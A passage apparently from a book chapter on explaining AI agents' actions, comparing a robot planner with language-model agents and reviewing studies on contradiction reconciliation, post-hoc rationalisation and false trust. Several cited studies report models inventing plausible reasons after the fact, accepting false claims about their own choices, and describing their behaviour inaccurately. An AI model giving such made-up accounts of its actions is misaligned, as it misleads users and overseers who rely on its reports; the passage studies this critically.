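One test of language models closely resembles the persuasion process. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, gave 13 models pairs of contradictory statements and asked them for a sentence that would make each pair compatible. For example, Cassie can hate coffee and still buy it every day if her job is to fetch it for her coworkers.

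An explanation succeeds if the second statement follows from the first statement and the explanation together, and if the explanation does not contradict the first statement. Another language model judges both conditions. The score doesn't measure whether the explanation is true, because Chan and colleagues wanted to test only the ability to come up with possible explanations. They expect later checks to establish which ones the evidence supports.

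When models generated reasoning text first, the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 62.6% of 195 pairs, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, succeeded on 16.4%. Doubling the length of the output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after allowing for how contradictory people had found each pair. The judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators (0.37 and 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.43).

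Language models therefore can't explain away everything, at least by this judge's standard. This limit offers little protection against false explanations, because how convincing an explanation is doesn't necessarily show whether it is true. Finding a plausible reason for tucking an arm is also probably easier than reconciling two contradictory statements.

The scoring can even favour a false explanation over a true one. Here is an invented pair about Fetch:

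- **First statement:** Fetch can drive with its arm out.
- **Second statement:** Fetch couldn't drive to location 2 without tucking its arm.

The explanation "Fetch topples whenever it drives with its arm out" fails because it contradicts the first statement, while "The corridor to location 2 is too narrow for its arm" passes. Model reconciliation would instead correct the first statement, since that is the user's mistake. The experiment assumes the first statement is true, which is reasonable for its purpose, but its score can't replace a comparison with M^R.

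Chan and colleagues also used this kind of scoring as a reward to train a small model. Its accuracy on murder mysteries rose from 38% to as much as 43%, so practice at reconciling statements may improve reasoning more generally. But if developers used the same reward to train an agent to explain its own actions, the reward would not depend on whether the agent gave its real reason or just a plausible one.

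### Reasons made up afterwards

If a user asks why Fetch crouched instead of tucking, a program can check the plan and find no crouching in it. A language model may explain the action anyway. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two responses, then told them they had chosen the other one and asked why. Nine objected almost every time, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive" and then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

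Some models relied on their own written reasons to notice the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 51.7% of cases when its first answer contained only the choice, compared with 1.5% when it had also given reasons. Six models objected almost every time, with or without reasons. People can also fail to notice. In a similar task with 50 participants, Wu secretly swapped the chosen response, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps.

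A reason is easier to recover when it is already in the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Before a model named an option, every run had the same transcript and therefore the same model state, so no particular choice existed. Once the model had named an option, its explanation fitted that option. But when the researchers put a secret choice and a reason in the prompt, the model later gave that reason.

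Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer. Participants in five groups of 25 judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column shows how often participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

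| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The table only weakly supports this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 percentage points and of correct answers by 14, and reasoning text didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers at all. With groups this small, the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

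The last column is more worrying. Participants found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, but the arguments weren't a record of that process. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after R1 had answered.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, suggests a partial substitute for M^R. It checks what a model believes by asking a neutral question three times, along with two questions about related details, and counts the belief as firmly held only if all the answers agree. We could ask the text-only agent in this way whether the corridor is too narrow. We would have reason to reject its explanation if the answers contradicted it, but even if they matched, we wouldn't know whether this belief had led the agent to tuck its arm.

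### The case for text

The planner's answer about the tucked arm is also incomplete, because the planner cannot explain why moving requires a tucked arm. Fetch may topple if its arm isn't tucked, but its planning model contains no facts about balance or toppling. The text-only agent's invented reply, "I would have tipped over", gives the actual reason for the rule, which is probably what the user wanted to know.

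Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to fill gaps in the vocabulary a program uses for its explanations. The program shows the user a situation in which an action fails and another in which it works, and asks which concept is present only in the second. It then shows more situations in which the action works, to check whether the concept is always present. This helps only if the user already knows the concept. The researchers know of no general method for teaching users new concepts, whereas a language model can bring up a concept such as balance without being asked and explain it in several ways.

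An explicit model can also be wrong about the world. If the engineers fit the counterweight and nobody updates the model, the planner will keep tucking the arm and explaining that this is necessary. Every guarantee in the first table will still hold in the outdated model. Someone also has to write the model, which is realistic for a robot with a few dozen actions but not for every errand people give an assistant.

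The model doesn't explain the planner's search either, such as why it chose one of two equally good orders. Reasoning text can at least influence what an agent does, as Okcu and colleagues' transplants showed.

### Which losses better practice could reduce

A plan that exists only as text can't have the first two guarantees in the table. A better language model may write better plans, but it doesn't supply a fixed standard for testing them unless it also writes a planning model. Without one, we also can't prove that the foil can't work, although simulations can show what usually happens. The truth rule can't be applied either, because there is no M^R to compare the explanation with.

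Contradictory answers, by contrast, result partly from how developers train language models. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-CTRL* that training usually scores each response separately, so a model can learn to describe its behaviour plausibly but incorrectly. They had a model state how it handles a type of request and, separately, respond to such requests. When they rewarded statements that matched the responses, another model's predictions of refusals improved from 36% to 92%.

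They also did the reverse, training the behaviour to fit the stated rules, which cut failures on a standard safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%. This is the closest that text comes to a planning model, where editing one line changes every later plan. But it requires a training run and makes the right behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

Using larger models may not be enough. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the smallest models gave badly misleading explanations more often than leading models did. But among the leading companies' closed models, larger ones didn't clearly give more useful explanations.

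Users and developers can also reduce some of the losses without training the agent. They can have it record its reasons before it acts, store corrections for later tasks, and ask it for arguments against its choice. They can check many of its statements directly, for instance by measuring the corridor. But to find out whether the agent tucked its arm because of the corridor's width, they would still have to repeat the errand several times in a wider corridor.
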